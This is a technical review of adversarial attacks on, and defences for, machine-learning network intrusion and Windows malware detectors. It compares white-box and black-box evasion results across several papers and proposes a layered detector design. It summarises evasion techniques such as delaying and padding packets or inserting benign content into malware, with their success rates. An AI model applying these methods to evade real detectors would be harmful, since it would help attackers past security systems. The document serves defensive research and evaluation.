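In *SHIELD-IDS*, Zaman and Shahzad (2026) present another defence whose accuracy does not show what it misses. They extend IDS-Anta, which chooses among classifiers by how well each has done on recent traffic. Measuring this requires the true labels of recent flows, which an operator rarely has in time.

The extended version, IDS-Anta++, adds three steps. It immediately labels unusual flows malicious, smooths the features of the rest by replacing each value with the median of itself and its two neighbours, and takes a majority vote of six classifiers. Neighbouring columns in a flow record may be unrelated, unlike neighbouring pixels in an image, where smoothing makes sense.

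Zaman and Shahzad generated FGSM attacks on a neural network and ZOO attacks on a random forest, then sent the altered flows through the whole system. They don't report the two attacks separately, so their results can't show whether white-box and black-box robustness differ. On CIC-IDS-2017, the undefended neural network was 72.0% accurate and IDS-Anta++ was 84.5% accurate. They report this as a gain of 17.4 percentage points, but the difference is 12.5 points. An undefended support vector machine (86.5%) and an undefended logistic regression (86.0%) were both more accurate than IDS-Anta++.

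The precision and F1 scores explain how simple undefended models could come out ahead. They are consistent with a test set in which 86.5% of flows belong to one class and the support vector machine assigned every flow to that class. If so, the undefended neural network correctly labelled about 40% of the rarer class, while IDS-Anta++ labelled none of it correctly. IDS-Anta++ would then have missed every attack if the rarer class was malicious, or raised a false alarm on every benign flow if it was benign. Zaman and Shahzad leave attacks designed to evade IDS-Anta++ to future work.

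## Does robustness carry over when the attacker must alter real traffic or programs?

Robustness often doesn't carry over. White-box tests usually change every input feature slightly, while an attacker who needs working packets or a working program can change only some features, sometimes by a lot. In the clearest experiment, on Windows malware, training against one kind of change gave no reliable protection against the other. An experiment on botnet traffic showed good protection, but its attacks edited features rather than packets.

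### Many small changes or a few large ones

*Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) divides common flow features into three groups. An outside attacker can directly change a flow's duration and the number of packets and bytes they send. Totals and rates change as a result. The victim's replies, the protocol and the ports stay the same.

Suppose a flow has ten packets in each direction and lasts one second, so its rate is 20 packets per second. If the attacker stretches it to 1.25 seconds, the rate falls to 16. A feature-space attack could lower the rate to 16 while leaving the duration at one second and the packet count at 20, which is impossible for a real flow.

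*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) lists four conditions that Pierazzi and colleagues set for realistic attacks. The attacker must be able to make the change, the altered object must keep its function, the change must survive preprocessing, and the result must look plausible. Feature-space attacks can ignore all four, so their success rates tend to be too high. Adding rules to the attack only partly fixes this. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) enforces eight arithmetic relations between flow features, but notes that a real packet sequence may still not exist for every altered flow.

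*Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* (2025) argues instead that feature-space tests already cover attacks on real traffic, because every such attack changes the features. The premise is correct, but a test covers an attack only if it permits the feature change that the attack produces. For example, a test that lets each feature move by up to 0.1 leaves out an attack that moves one feature by 1.

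A linear detector with weights $w_i$ shows why training against one kind of change may not protect against the other. The most that each attacker can lower the detector's $z$ is

$$\text{all features, by } \varepsilon:\ \ \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| \qquad\qquad \text{one feature, by } \Delta:\ \ \Delta \max_{i \in C} |w_i|$$

where $C$ is the set of features that the attacker controls. Training against small changes to all features keeps the sum of the weights low, but it doesn't stop the detector from relying heavily on one feature.

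Two invented detectors with ten features each give a flood a $z$ of 0.3. One has ten weights of 0.1, and the other has a single nonzero weight of 0.6. Moving all ten features by 0.4 lowers $z$ to −0.1 on the detector with spread-out weights, so the flood evades it, but only to 0.06 on the single-weight detector. Moving one weighted feature by 1 instead lowers $z$ to 0.2 on the spread-out detector and −0.3 on the single-weight one, so the flood evades only the single-weight detector. Training on small changes would favour the single-weight detector, which a realistic attacker could easily evade. But if its one weighted feature were the number of reply packets, which the attacker can't directly change, it would resist both attacks.

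### A malware detector tested both ways

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, trained a detector against each kind of change and then tested it against both. They started with AdvDA, which converts a Windows program file into an image and classifies the image with a neural network. AdvDA is designed to be retrained regularly as malware changes. Each update combines older labelled files with 500 recent ones and trains the network to represent old and new files similarly. They simulated five monthly updates in 2024 and tested each on the following month's malware.

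The white-box attack, PGD, had full access to the model and could change every pixel of the image by up to 2/255 or 8/255 of the pixel range. The altered image need not correspond to any program. The black-box attack, MalGuise, modified the program itself by adding instructions that don't affect what it does. MalGuise had access only to the detector's score, which it used to choose among possible modifications. The file could grow by at most 5%.

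They compared nine models: the undefended AdvDA, six trained on PGD examples and two trained on MalGuise examples. All eight defended models trained on altered versions of the recent files but used the older files differently. In the table, "loss" means PGD altered the older files to raise the classification loss, and "output" means it altered them to change the model's output as much as possible. The results are averages over the five months and three detection thresholds, set to flag 0.5%, 1% and 2% of benign files.

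| Training attack | Older files | ASR, PGD at 8/255 | ASR, MalGuise | Unaltered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unaltered | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| PGD at 2/255 | Unaltered | 99.9% | 15.0% | 68.4% |
| PGD at 2/255 | Altered (loss) | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| PGD at 2/255 | Altered (output) | 86.7% | 11.6% | 69.0% |
| PGD at 8/255 | Unaltered | 79.5% | 14.1% | 58.8% |
| PGD at 8/255 | Altered (loss) | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
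| PGD at 8/255 | Altered (output) | 15.6% | 14.8% | 60.1% |
| MalGuise | Unaltered | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise | Altered | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Adversarial training protected the model against the attack used in training, but only against small changes. When PGD could change each pixel by at most 2/255, it succeeded every time on the undefended model. It succeeded on only 3.2% of files when the model had been trained on older files that PGD had altered, within the same limit, to raise the loss. When the limit rose to 8/255, the same trained model failed on 75.9% of files.

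Neither kind of training reliably helped against the other attack. PGD still succeeded every time against the MalGuise-trained models, at both limits. MalGuise succeeded on 10.2% to 15.0% of files against the PGD-trained models, compared with 12.9% against the undefended one. These differences mean little, since the undefended model's rate had a standard deviation of 8.8 points across the five months. Li and colleagues attribute the lack of transfer to the fact that PGD alters every pixel slightly, while MalGuise alters only a few parts of the file.

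The PGD-trained models therefore became much more robust to white-box attacks, while their robustness to black-box attacks stayed about the same. On the model trained on PGD at 2/255 with the older files altered to raise the loss, the black-box attack succeeded 13.8% of the time, compared with 3.2% for the white-box attack at that limit. The two attackers could make different changes, so neither success rate sets a bound on the other, and the higher black-box rate does not suggest gradient masking as it normally would.

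The experiment also varies two things at once, because the PGD attacker knows more than the MalGuise attacker and can make different changes. Li and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows the model's weights and modifies real programs. Such an attacker might do much better than MalGuise, so the 5.1% and 3.2% rates apply only to attackers who don't know the weights.

MalGuise's low success rate on the undefended model doesn't seem to come from a faulty attack, since the same software succeeded on over 90% of files against MalConv, a detector that reads raw bytes. Li and colleagues suggest that AdvDA's network responds to the overall pattern of the image and largely ignores small local changes. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the network.

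### The cost in missed malware

Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine models had detected before the attack, which they call the common malware set. A model's attack success rate (ASR) covers only malware that the model initially detected, so without a common set, each model would have been tested on a different set of files.

This makes the comparison fairer but the test easier. The model trained on MalGuise versions of both old and recent files caught less than a third of unaltered malware, which excluded many files from the common set. The remaining files were the easiest to detect, so attacks on other malware might succeed more often. The set was also small, with 54 to 541 files depending on the month and threshold. With 54 files, a single file changes the success rate by almost two percentage points.

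A rough estimate of the share of MalGuise-altered malware each model would catch is the share of unaltered malware it catches multiplied by one minus the attack success rate (ASR). This estimate is 61% for the undefended model and 66% for the model trained on MalGuise versions of only the recent files. Training on MalGuise versions of the older files as well reduces the estimate to 30%, even though the ASR is lower, and raises the training time from 0.76 to 18.4 hours per update.

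The model with the lowest ASR under PGD at 8/255 has an estimate of 52%, nine points below the undefended model. By this measure, PGD training made the detector worse against realistic black-box attacks, because the trained detector missed more malware even before the attacks. This is a trade-off in the strict sense, though the estimate assumes that the success rates from the common set also apply to harder files.

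### When unrealistic training examples help

Realistic training examples can be very slow to produce. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) report that altering a malware file and checking that it still worked took 45 seconds, while PGD altered its features in 0.002 seconds. They tested whether training on the faster, unrealistic examples protects against realistic attacks, and found that it depended on the task.

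For botnet traffic, the realistic attack was FENCE, which changes flow features but preserves the relations between them. For text, it was TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms. For malware, it was AIMED, which modifies program files and runs them to check that they still work. PGD generated the unrealistic examples for botnets and malware, and an attack that misspells words generated those for text. The table gives accuracy under the realistic attack. Neris, Rbot and Virut are three sets of botnet traffic.

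| Task | No added training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet, Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet, Rbot | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet, Virut | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Film reviews | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Malware | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

None of the botnet examples generated by PGD obeyed the constraints on real flow features, yet training on them worked as well as training on examples from FENCE. For malware, training on PGD examples barely helped, and raising their number from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference. Examples from another attack didn't help either, although they obeyed the known constraints on file features, and accuracy stayed at about 76%.

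Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the results by comparing the changes the attacks made, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity between PGD and FENCE was 0.88 to 0.97, and both attacks relied most on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. For malware, the similarity between PGD and AIMED was only 0.39, and AIMED's changes were about 2,000 times as large by the researchers' measure.

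They also describe the botnet changes as similar in size, but on Neris, FENCE's were about four times as large as PGD's. Since training still worked on Neris, the direction of the changes may matter more than their size. The linear example fits this explanation. If both attacks mainly change the same feature, training against either teaches the detector to rely less on that feature.

However, the perfect botnet scores need more testing. FENCE uses the model's gradient, so gradient masking could stop it, and Dyrmishi and colleagues report no gradient-free attack on the trained detectors. The scores also cover only botnet flows, so a detector that labelled every flow as botnet traffic would score 100%. The Rbot detector's AUC was 63.52% after PGD training, not far above chance. AUC doesn't depend on the detection threshold, so it doesn't measure how many benign flows the detector flagged.

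The contrast between botnets and malware may come from differences in the attacks and the training as well as the type of data. FENCE is a gradient-based attack on features, like PGD, while AIMED is a black-box attack on real files. The botnet detector was a neural network trained on new adversarial examples throughout. The malware detector was a random forest, so the researchers computed the PGD examples on a separate neural network and retrained the forest once. This weaker training could account for part of the failure on malware.

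### Attacks that change packets

*Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested an attacker who alters network packets rather than features. The attacker may delay the original packets and add harmless ones between them, but may not delete or reorder any. In the main tests, the attacker could add up to half as many packets as there were originally and make the traffic last up to five times as long.

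The attacker never sees the target classifier or its outputs. They train a surrogate on their own traffic, use it to find feature values that look benign, and then search for permitted changes that bring the real traffic close to those values. The attack was tested against Kitsune, a detector that flags departures from normal traffic. The table shows the share of previously detected malicious traffic that escaped detection, grouped by how many of Kitsune's features the attacker knew.

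| Malicious traffic | All features known | Half known | None known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet scanning | 99.42% | 98.77% | 83.46% |
| Fuzzing (sending unexpected inputs) | 98.69% | 98.64% | 82.68% |
| Port scan | 97.66% | 72.72% | 35.56% |
| SSDP flood | 78.53% | 68.79% | 53.19% |
| Password guessing | 71.81% | 52.43% | 49.50% |
| Flood from many machines | 55.94% | 41.22% | 33.06% |

Knowing the detector's features helped the attacker most with port scans and least with botnet scanning and fuzzing. Even without that knowledge, the attacker hid at least 33% of each kind of traffic. Han and colleagues suggest that the flood from many machines was hardest to hide because it differed so much from normal traffic that the permitted changes could rarely make it similar enough.

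They also ran an earlier white-box attack that made similar changes to packets and used the target's own scores. It did worse than their black-box attack on every detector they compared. Against an isolation forest using flow features, it hid none of the botnet traffic, while the black-box attack hid 37.31%. The white-box attack should have done at least as well, so it must have searched poorly, and testing with it alone would have made this detector seem immune.

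Han and colleagues replayed the altered traffic on a test network to check that it still did harm. The attacks kept their effect, but the floods became slower, which the researchers accept as long as the slowdown stays within the time limit. This is generous to the attacker, since a flood that lasts five times as long might reach the victim at about a fifth of its original rate.

They then tested three defences on Kitsune. They found that adversarial training had a "very limited and unstable defensive effect". They trained on the benign-looking feature values that the attacker aims for, which need not match any real traffic. They explain that this makes those values harder to find, but the attacker can still exploit the same vulnerable features. Ordinary feature selection, which drops redundant or irrelevant features, worked better in some cases.

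The most effective defence removed the 20% of features that the attack could most easily push towards benign values. Han and colleagues report that it reduced the evasion rate by more than 50% in most cases, while the F1 score on ordinary traffic changed by no more than 5%. In the linear example, this is like removing the weights on features the attacker controls. However, they chose the features by simulating the same attack they used in the test, so an attacker who concentrated on the remaining features might do better.

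Detectors designed to be robust can also fail against altered packets. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*, tested an attacker who learns only whether traffic gets through. The attack makes malicious traffic resemble normal traffic, and succeeded more than 96.65% of the time across 80 scenarios and six detectors. Some detectors had resisted earlier attacks, and others had mathematical guarantees of robustness. These guarantees cover only changes up to a stated size, so an attack that makes larger changes can succeed without contradicting them. The attack requires a detector that blocks traffic rather than only alerting its operator.

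### A filter in front of the detector

Debicha and colleagues tested a defence that tries to recognise altered flows before they reach the detector. Their attacker is an outsider who trains a substitute model and moves the three controllable features towards their average values in benign traffic, changing as few of them as possible. The attacker's and defender's training data came from different halves of the same dataset, whereas a real outsider's data would probably resemble the defender's less closely.

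All four undefended detectors scored above 90% on unaltered traffic from two datasets of connected devices. Under attack, average detection rates fell to 49% for a nearest-neighbour model, 52% for a decision tree, 53% for a random forest and 64% for XGBoost. The attacker often needed to change only the flow's duration, typically by about a second or less.

The defence uses 13 small classifiers, each of which judges from one feature whether someone has altered the flow. It combines their answers, weighting each classifier by how reliable it was in earlier tests. The better of two ways of combining them raised detection to between 63% and 74%, a gain of 10 to 19 percentage points. The attacker can't change five of the 13 features, so the classifiers for those features have no direct trace of tampering to find.

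When the attacker's substitute model was a random forest and the defender used a decision tree, the other way of combining the answers lowered detection from 50% to 39%. This is hard to explain, because a filter that only removes suspicious flows shouldn't let more malicious ones through. The two tests may have used different flows or settings.

Debicha and colleagues say the filter preserves performance on clean traffic because it leaves the detector unchanged. But every benign flow that the filter wrongly rejects is a new false alarm, and they give no false-positive rate for the combined system. They trained and tested the filter on the same attack. They did not compare it with adversarial training or replay the altered traffic to check that the attacks still worked.

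## How could a balanced defence be designed?

A designer first has to decide what "balanced" means, because different objectives favour different defences. Training on several kinds of input change, or mixing a robust model with an ordinary one, can spread protection more evenly across attacks, but usually reduces robustness to one of them. For intrusion detection, a reasonable design would combine a model trained on feasible traffic changes with two measures that hinder query attackers. Researchers have tested such parts separately, mostly on images and malware, so the combination described below is a proposal.

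### Choosing the objective

Let $R_w$, $R_b$ and $R_c$ be a model's error rates under white-box attack, under black-box attack and on unaltered inputs. The designer could choose the parameters $\theta$ in any of these ways:

$$\text{average:}\quad \min_\theta\; q\,R_w(\theta) + (1-q)\,R_b(\theta)$$

$$\text{worst case:}\quad \min_\theta\; \max\{R_w(\theta),\, R_b(\theta)\}$$

$$\text{white-box with floors:}\quad \min_\theta\; R_w(\theta) \quad \text{subject to } R_b(\theta) \le r_b,\ \ R_c(\theta) \le r_c$$

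Here $q$ is the share of attacks that are white-box, and $r_b$ and $r_c$ are the highest error rates the operator will accept.

In an invented example, defence A keeps 70% accuracy under white-box attack and 80% under black-box attack, while defence B keeps 50% and 92%. If a fraction $q$ of attacks are white-box, A's average accuracy is $80 - 10q$ and B's is $92 - 42q$, so A is better on average once more than 37.5% of attacks are white-box. A is better on the worst case whatever the mix of attacks, by 70% to 50%. If the operator sets a floor on black-box accuracy, the choice depends on the floor. A floor of 85% rules out A, while a floor of 80% admits both defences and favours A for its higher white-box accuracy.

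The average requires an estimate of $q$, which few operators can make and which could change suddenly if the model leaked. The worst-case objective ignores black-box results if both attackers may make the same changes and the white-box attack is the best possible one, because white-box error is then always at least as high as black-box error. Floors most directly express the aim of improving white-box robustness without losing performance elsewhere, but floors that are too strict may rule out every defence. An intrusion detector also needs separate limits on false alarms and missed attacks, because benign flows would dominate a single error rate.

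Error rates change in jumps, so ordinary gradient training can't enforce the floors directly. A simple alternative is to train several models with different weightings of the attacks, discard those that fall below a floor on held-out flows, and keep the one with the lowest white-box error.

### Training on several kinds of change

The worst-case objective is more useful when attackers can make different kinds of change. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define two error rates for a classifier $f$ facing the perturbation sets $S_1, \dots, S_n$:

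$$R^{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \Pr\big[f(x+\delta)\ne y \text{ for some } \delta \in S_k\big]$$

$$R^{\text{max}} = \Pr\big[f(x+\delta)\ne y \text{ for some } \delta \in S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_n\big]$$

The second describes an attacker who picks the most effective kind of change for each input. Suppose one attack fools a detector only on the first of two flows and another fools it only on the second. Accuracy is 50% under either attack alone but 0% against an attacker who can choose between them.

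Each error rate corresponds to a training method. Both methods generate an adversarial example of every kind for each input. The "avg" method trains on all of them, while the "max" method trains only on the one with the highest loss.

Tramèr and Boneh also prove that robustness to two kinds of change can be incompatible. In their artificial task, the label is $+1$ or $-1$, and each input has one strong feature that usually equals the label and many weak features that are only slightly correlated with it. If there are 100 weak features, each averaging 0.2 times the label with a standard deviation of 1, a classifier that adds them up is 97.7% accurate. An attacker who may change the features by 2 in total reduces this only to 96.4%, but one who may shift every feature by 0.4 reduces it to 2.3%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature resists the shift of 0.4, but the first attacker can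 reverse that feature by applying the whole change of 2 to it. Averaged over these two attacks, every classifier has an error of at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same label.

Results on real data are less extreme. Tramèr and Boneh trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 against attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel value ($\ell_\infty$) and attacks with a limit on the sum of all the changes ($\ell_1$). The last row gives the ideal results, which a single model would reach if it matched the best specialist on each kind of attack.

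| Training | Accuracy when the attacker picks the kind | Average accuracy over both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ changes only | 16.4% | 44.9% |
| $\ell_1$ changes only | 53.1% | 60.0% |
| Both, "avg" | 59.4% | 62.5% |
| Both, "max" | 61.1% | 64.1% |
| Ideal | 66.2% | 68.6% |

Training on both kinds did much better than training on $\ell_\infty$ changes alone, but fell about five points short of the ideal.

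Even the union can leave out attacks that combine kinds of change. A model trained with "max" on $\ell_\infty$ changes and small rotations and shifts kept 65.7% accuracy when the attacker chose one or the other, but only 56.0% when the attacker could mix them within proportionally reduced limits. An attacker can likewise delay packets and add new ones in the same network flow, so the training attack should allow both at once.

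Gradient masking can also spoil this kind of training. On MNIST, a model trained against three kinds of change learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, which stops small noise. A larger change to one pixel could still cross the threshold, but the training attacks missed such changes because the gradient below the threshold was zero, as in the flat detector. Gradient-free attacks cut the model's accuracy to 52%.

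Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, attribute part of the shortfall to training attacks that each search only one perturbation set. Their method, multi steepest descent, makes the choice at every step of the attack:

1. From the current change $\delta^t$, take one gradient step suited to each kind of change.
2. Project each result into its own permitted set, which gives one candidate per kind.
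3. Keep the candidate with the highest loss as $\delta^{t+1}$, and repeat.

In symbols, with $v_k$ the step suited to set $S_k$,

$$\delta_k^{t+1} = \Pi_{S_k}\big(\delta^t + v_k(\delta^t)\big), \qquad \delta^{t+1} = \arg\max_{\delta_k^{t+1}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta_k^{t+1},\, y)$$

The search can start with many small changes and switch to a few large ones if that raises the loss more. The finished change always stays within at least one of the limits. All the candidates start from the same point, so each step needs only one gradient, plus one loss calculation per kind of change. The "avg" and "max" methods instead run a separate attack for each kind, so their computation grows in proportion to the number of kinds.

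On CIFAR-10, multi steepest descent reached 47.0% accuracy against an attacker who could choose among three kinds of change, compared with 40.6% for earlier methods. On MNIST, the figures were 58.4% and 42.1%. The 47.0% isn't comparable with the 61.1% in the table, because Maini and colleagues allowed larger changes and a third kind of change. Architecture may also help. According to Djilani and colleagues, other researchers have shown that a vision transformer with convolutional first layers generalises best to kinds of change it wasn't trained on.

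For traffic, "max" or "avg" may be easier to use than multi steepest descent. They need only finished examples, which could come from a program that alters packets, while multi steepest descent needs gradients and a way to project a change back onto feasible traffic. The designer should also leave out changes that no attacker can make, since resisting them may reduce accuracy without any benefit. Unrealistic examples are worth including only if they can replace realistic ones and take less computation to produce, as in the botnet experiment by Dyrmishi and colleagues but not in their malware experiment.

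### Mixing a robust model with an ordinary one

Adversarial training often lowers clean accuracy, and a designer may try to recover it by averaging a robust model with an ordinary one. Let the mix give the robust model a weight of $\alpha$:

$$p_{\text{mix}}(x) = \alpha\, p_{\text{robust}}(x) + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{ordinary}}(x)$$

Mixing the two models can raise clean accuracy. Suppose $\alpha = 0.6$ and a detector flags a flow when its probability of being malicious exceeds 0.5. The robust model gives an unaltered malicious flow a probability of 0.40 and would miss it, but the ordinary model gives it 0.95. The mix gives it 0.62 and catches it.

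Suppose an attack drives the ordinary model's probability to 0. If the robust model still gives the flow 0.90, the mix gives it 0.54 and flags it. If the robust model gives it 0.75, the mix gives it only 0.45 and lets it pass, although the robust model alone would have caught it. In general, if the robust model's probability for the correct label exceeds that of every other label by more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, here 0.67, the mix classifies the flow correctly whatever the ordinary model does. Mixing therefore works best when the robust model is much more confident in its correct answers than in its mistakes.

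The blended image classifier that Djilani and colleagues tested uses a more complicated, nonlinear mix, but the same reasoning helps to explain its results. It combines a robust Swin-L network with a ConvNeXt V2 network, so Swin-L alone is a natural comparison. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attack | Attacker's surrogates | Swin-L alone | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack (white-box) | None | 25.98% | 25.48% |
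| BASES | Ordinary | 1.26% | 4.77% |
| BASES | Robust | 12.55% | 11.77% |
| MI-FGSM | Ordinary | 0.51% | 2.00% |
| MI-FGSM | Robust | 8.94% | 7.59% |
| TREMBA | Ordinary | 1.25% | 2.94% |
| TREMBA | Robust | 4.40% | 5.33% |

Attacks from ordinary surrogates worked better against the mix than against Swin-L. With robust surrogates, BASES and MI-FGSM worked better against Swin-L, probably because changes computed on robust surrogates are less likely to fool the mix's ordinary half. Against an attacker who tries both kinds of surrogate, the mix is slightly safer than Swin-L under BASES and MI-FGSM and slightly less safe under TREMBA.

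The mix's half-point advantage under AutoAttack is doubtful, because Djilani and colleagues also report lower robust accuracy for it, 58.50% against 59.56%. If the mix had both higher clean accuracy and a lower attack success rate, its robust accuracy would be higher. They say that its designers improved clean accuracy but give no figure, so this comparison doesn't show how much clean accuracy the mix gains.

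### Giving altered inputs their own classes

In *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, Levi and Kontorovich (2023) protect clean accuracy within a single model by doubling the number of classes. A two-class detector would learn benign, malicious, altered benign and altered malicious. For each training input, PGD pushes a copy towards a randomly chosen wrong class, and the model learns to put that copy in the altered version of its true class. At run time, the system picks the most probable class and reports the original label for that class.

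Separate classes let the model draw two simple boundaries instead of one complicated boundary around both clean and altered inputs. Levi and Kontorovich support this with a bound on the gap between training error and error on new data. For $k$ classes, $n$ examples and boundaries of complexity $V$, the bound changes as follows if each boundary splits into two that are half as complex:

$$\sqrt{\frac{V + \log(k/\delta)}{n}} \;\longrightarrow\; \sqrt{\frac{V/2 + \log(2k/\delta)}{n}}$$

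Here $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. With $V = 100$, $k = 2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound shrinks by about 28%. Real data may not split so neatly, and Levi and Kontorovich present the argument only as a plausible explanation.

Their model was 95.01% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images. They say they aim for significant robustness with little loss of clean accuracy, and do not try to match the most robust models. Alatawi's detectors also had a class for altered flows, but only one, which doesn't record whether the original flow was benign.

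A detector's rule for combining classes would need to be chosen carefully. Suppose a flow gets probabilities of 0.40 for benign, 0.30 for malicious and 0.30 for altered malicious. Benign has the highest single probability, so the flow passes, even though the two malicious classes total 0.60. Adding the probabilities of each class and its altered version would catch it but could cause more false alarms.

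### What happened in a layered malware detector

In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built a three-layer detector and attacked it as a whole. The first layer compares a program with lists of known malicious patterns and known safe files. The second, a boosted-tree model, examines the file without running it. The third, a neural network, classifies the program by its behaviour in an emulator, which takes about eight seconds.

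They compared two ways of passing programs along. In the standard version, the second layer can declare a program malicious but can't clear it, so nearly every benign program goes through the emulator. In the filtered versions, the second layer also clears any program with an estimated malware probability below a low threshold. The standard version took at least four seconds per program on average, roughly ten times as long as most of the others.

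The filter saved time, but attackers could now succeed by evading the second layer alone. Ponte and colleagues altered 700 malware files by padding them or inserting content from benign programs, and found that the standard version was the most robust against almost every type of attacker. The fastest filtered version still caught about 96% of unaltered malware with about 1% false positives, so a test without attacks would not have revealed the problem. AMDS, the adaptive traffic defence, has a similar fast route for flows that its ensemble classifies confidently.

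Filtering the training data weakened the third layer as well. In the fastest version, the third layer trained on 3,373 behaviour reports instead of 67,611 and stopped almost none of the attacks that got past the first two layers.

The pattern lists stopped about 75% of attacks on the standard version when the lists were secret, but only about 25% once the attacker knew them. Inserted content sometimes matches a malicious pattern by accident, and an attacker who knows the patterns can avoid these matches. Knowing the second layer's model but not the patterns did not weaken the first layer in this way. The attacks also slowed the system down, because altered files were larger and more of them reached the emulator.

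These results probably overstate the robustness of every version. Ponte and colleagues computed their attacks on the early layers or a surrogate and then tried them on the whole system. An attacker who optimised against the whole system would do at least as well.

### A layered design for network traffic

A comparable intrusion detector could have three parts:

1. **A classifier trained on feasible changes.** The training attack delays and pads packets, recomputes the flow features and keeps the version with the highest loss. The designer also removes features that an attacker can easily push towards benign values, provided that detection of ordinary attacks stays above its floor.
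2. **Limited output.** Analysts see the scores, while outsiders see at most whether the system blocked a connection.
3. **A query monitor.** It stores a fingerprint of each flow and raises an alert when a sender submits a suspicious run of near-copies.

If one part flags a flow, no other part may clear it. This rule follows the standard version of the malware detector and avoids the shortcut in the filtered versions. The table gives the expected effect of each part, inferred from the separate experiments.

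| Part | White-box attacker | Transfer attacker | Query attacker | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on feasible changes | Helps against changes like those in training | Helps against changes like those in training | Helps against changes like those in training | May rise | None beyond an ordinary classifier |
| Limited output | No effect | No effect | Prevents score-based attacks but not label-only ones | No effect | None |
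| Query monitor | No effect if the search is offline | No effect if the attacker submits only finished flows | Detects long runs of similar flows | Rise if routine traffic is repetitive | One comparison with stored flows |

The classifier has the best direct support. The malware experiment by Li and colleagues supports training it on realistic changes, and the packet-level tests by Han and colleagues support removing vulnerable features. The evidence for the query monitor comes only from images.

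Each part of a defence can add false alerts. On the invented network with 999,900 benign flows a day, a classifier with a 1% false-positive rate raises 9,999 false alerts. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.5% of benign flows, independently of the classifier, would bring the total to about 14,900. The limit on false alerts should therefore apply to the classifier and monitor combined.

A perturbation remover such as MAPE could be a fourth part of the defence, since it runs outside the classifier. Liu and colleagues report average defence rates of over 95.1% against transfer attacks on CIFAR-10. But it suits traffic less well than images because, if an attacker actually delayed the packets, subtracting the delay from the features would describe a flow that never occurred.

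### How the parts affect one another

Limiting the model's output should make the monitor more effective. Without scores, an attacker has to search using labels alone, which usually takes more queries and so gives the monitor a longer sequence to detect. Adversarial training may partly undo this benefit. Rahmati and colleagues found evidence that it flattens the decision boundary, which would let a label-only attacker find a small change in fewer queries.

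The monitor can also leak information. If it blocks a sender as soon as it detects a run of similar flows, the attacker learns how many it allows and can stay below that number or use several machines. Comparing flows across all senders would catch some of this evasion, but would also match more routine traffic. An alert that only analysts see leaks less, but the malicious flows continue until someone responds.

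Removing features creates another conflict if the monitor uses the same reduced set as the classifier. Flows that differ only in the removed features become identical, which exposes some attackers but also makes more benign flows look like repeats. The monitor could keep the full set, since it doesn't decide whether a single flow looks benign. If the designer later retrains the classifier, the training data should include flows the monitor has already caught. Otherwise, the classifier may become weak on those flows, as the emulator layer did in the malware detector.

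The outer parts can change which classifier is better. Suppose they stop 60% of the black-box attacks that would otherwise succeed against defences A and B. A's black-box accuracy rises from 80% to 92%, and B's from 92% to 96.8%. This reduces A's disadvantage against black-box attacks, so the share of white-box attacks above which A is better on average falls from 37.5% to about 19%. If attackers switch from queries to transfer attacks, which the outer parts do not stop, the threshold returns to 37.5%.

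## How should the balance be measured?

A defence is balanced if it makes white-box attacks succeed less often and raises the success rate of black-box attacks by no more than a small margin. To test this fairly, researchers need to allow both attackers the same range of changes, set every detector to the same false-positive rate and run new attacks on each defended model. They also need to test enough flows to rule out a larger increase in black-box success. Ready-made sets of attacks cover part of this testing, but the standard set for images is poorly suited to flow records and even less suited to decision trees.

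### Permitted changes and false alarms

White-box and black-box results are comparable only if both attackers choose from the same perturbation set, so the tester has to fix that set first. For traffic, Vitorino and colleagues require an altered flow to be valid, meaning that it obeys the rules of network traffic, and coherent, meaning that it still behaves like its class of attack. In the failed Slowloris changes from the first section, the impossible gaps break validity, and the gaps that outlast the server's timeout break coherence. Vitorino and colleagues list 26 attack methods and judge that only five could respect such constraints. Those five do not include FGSM, PGD, ZOO or HopSkipJump, so a tester who uses any of these four has to add the constraints.

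An attack that ends in an impossible flow should count as a failed attack. The tester should also report how often this happens, because a detector tested only on impossible flows would look perfectly robust.

Detectors should be compared at the same false-positive rate. Suppose an attack lowers a malicious flow's score to 0.55, and the defended detector still flags it because its threshold is 0.5. If that threshold also flags 2% of benign flows, while the undefended detector flags 1%, some of the apparent robustness comes from flagging more traffic overall. Raising the threshold to 0.6 might lower the false-positive rate to 1%, but the altered flow would then go undetected.

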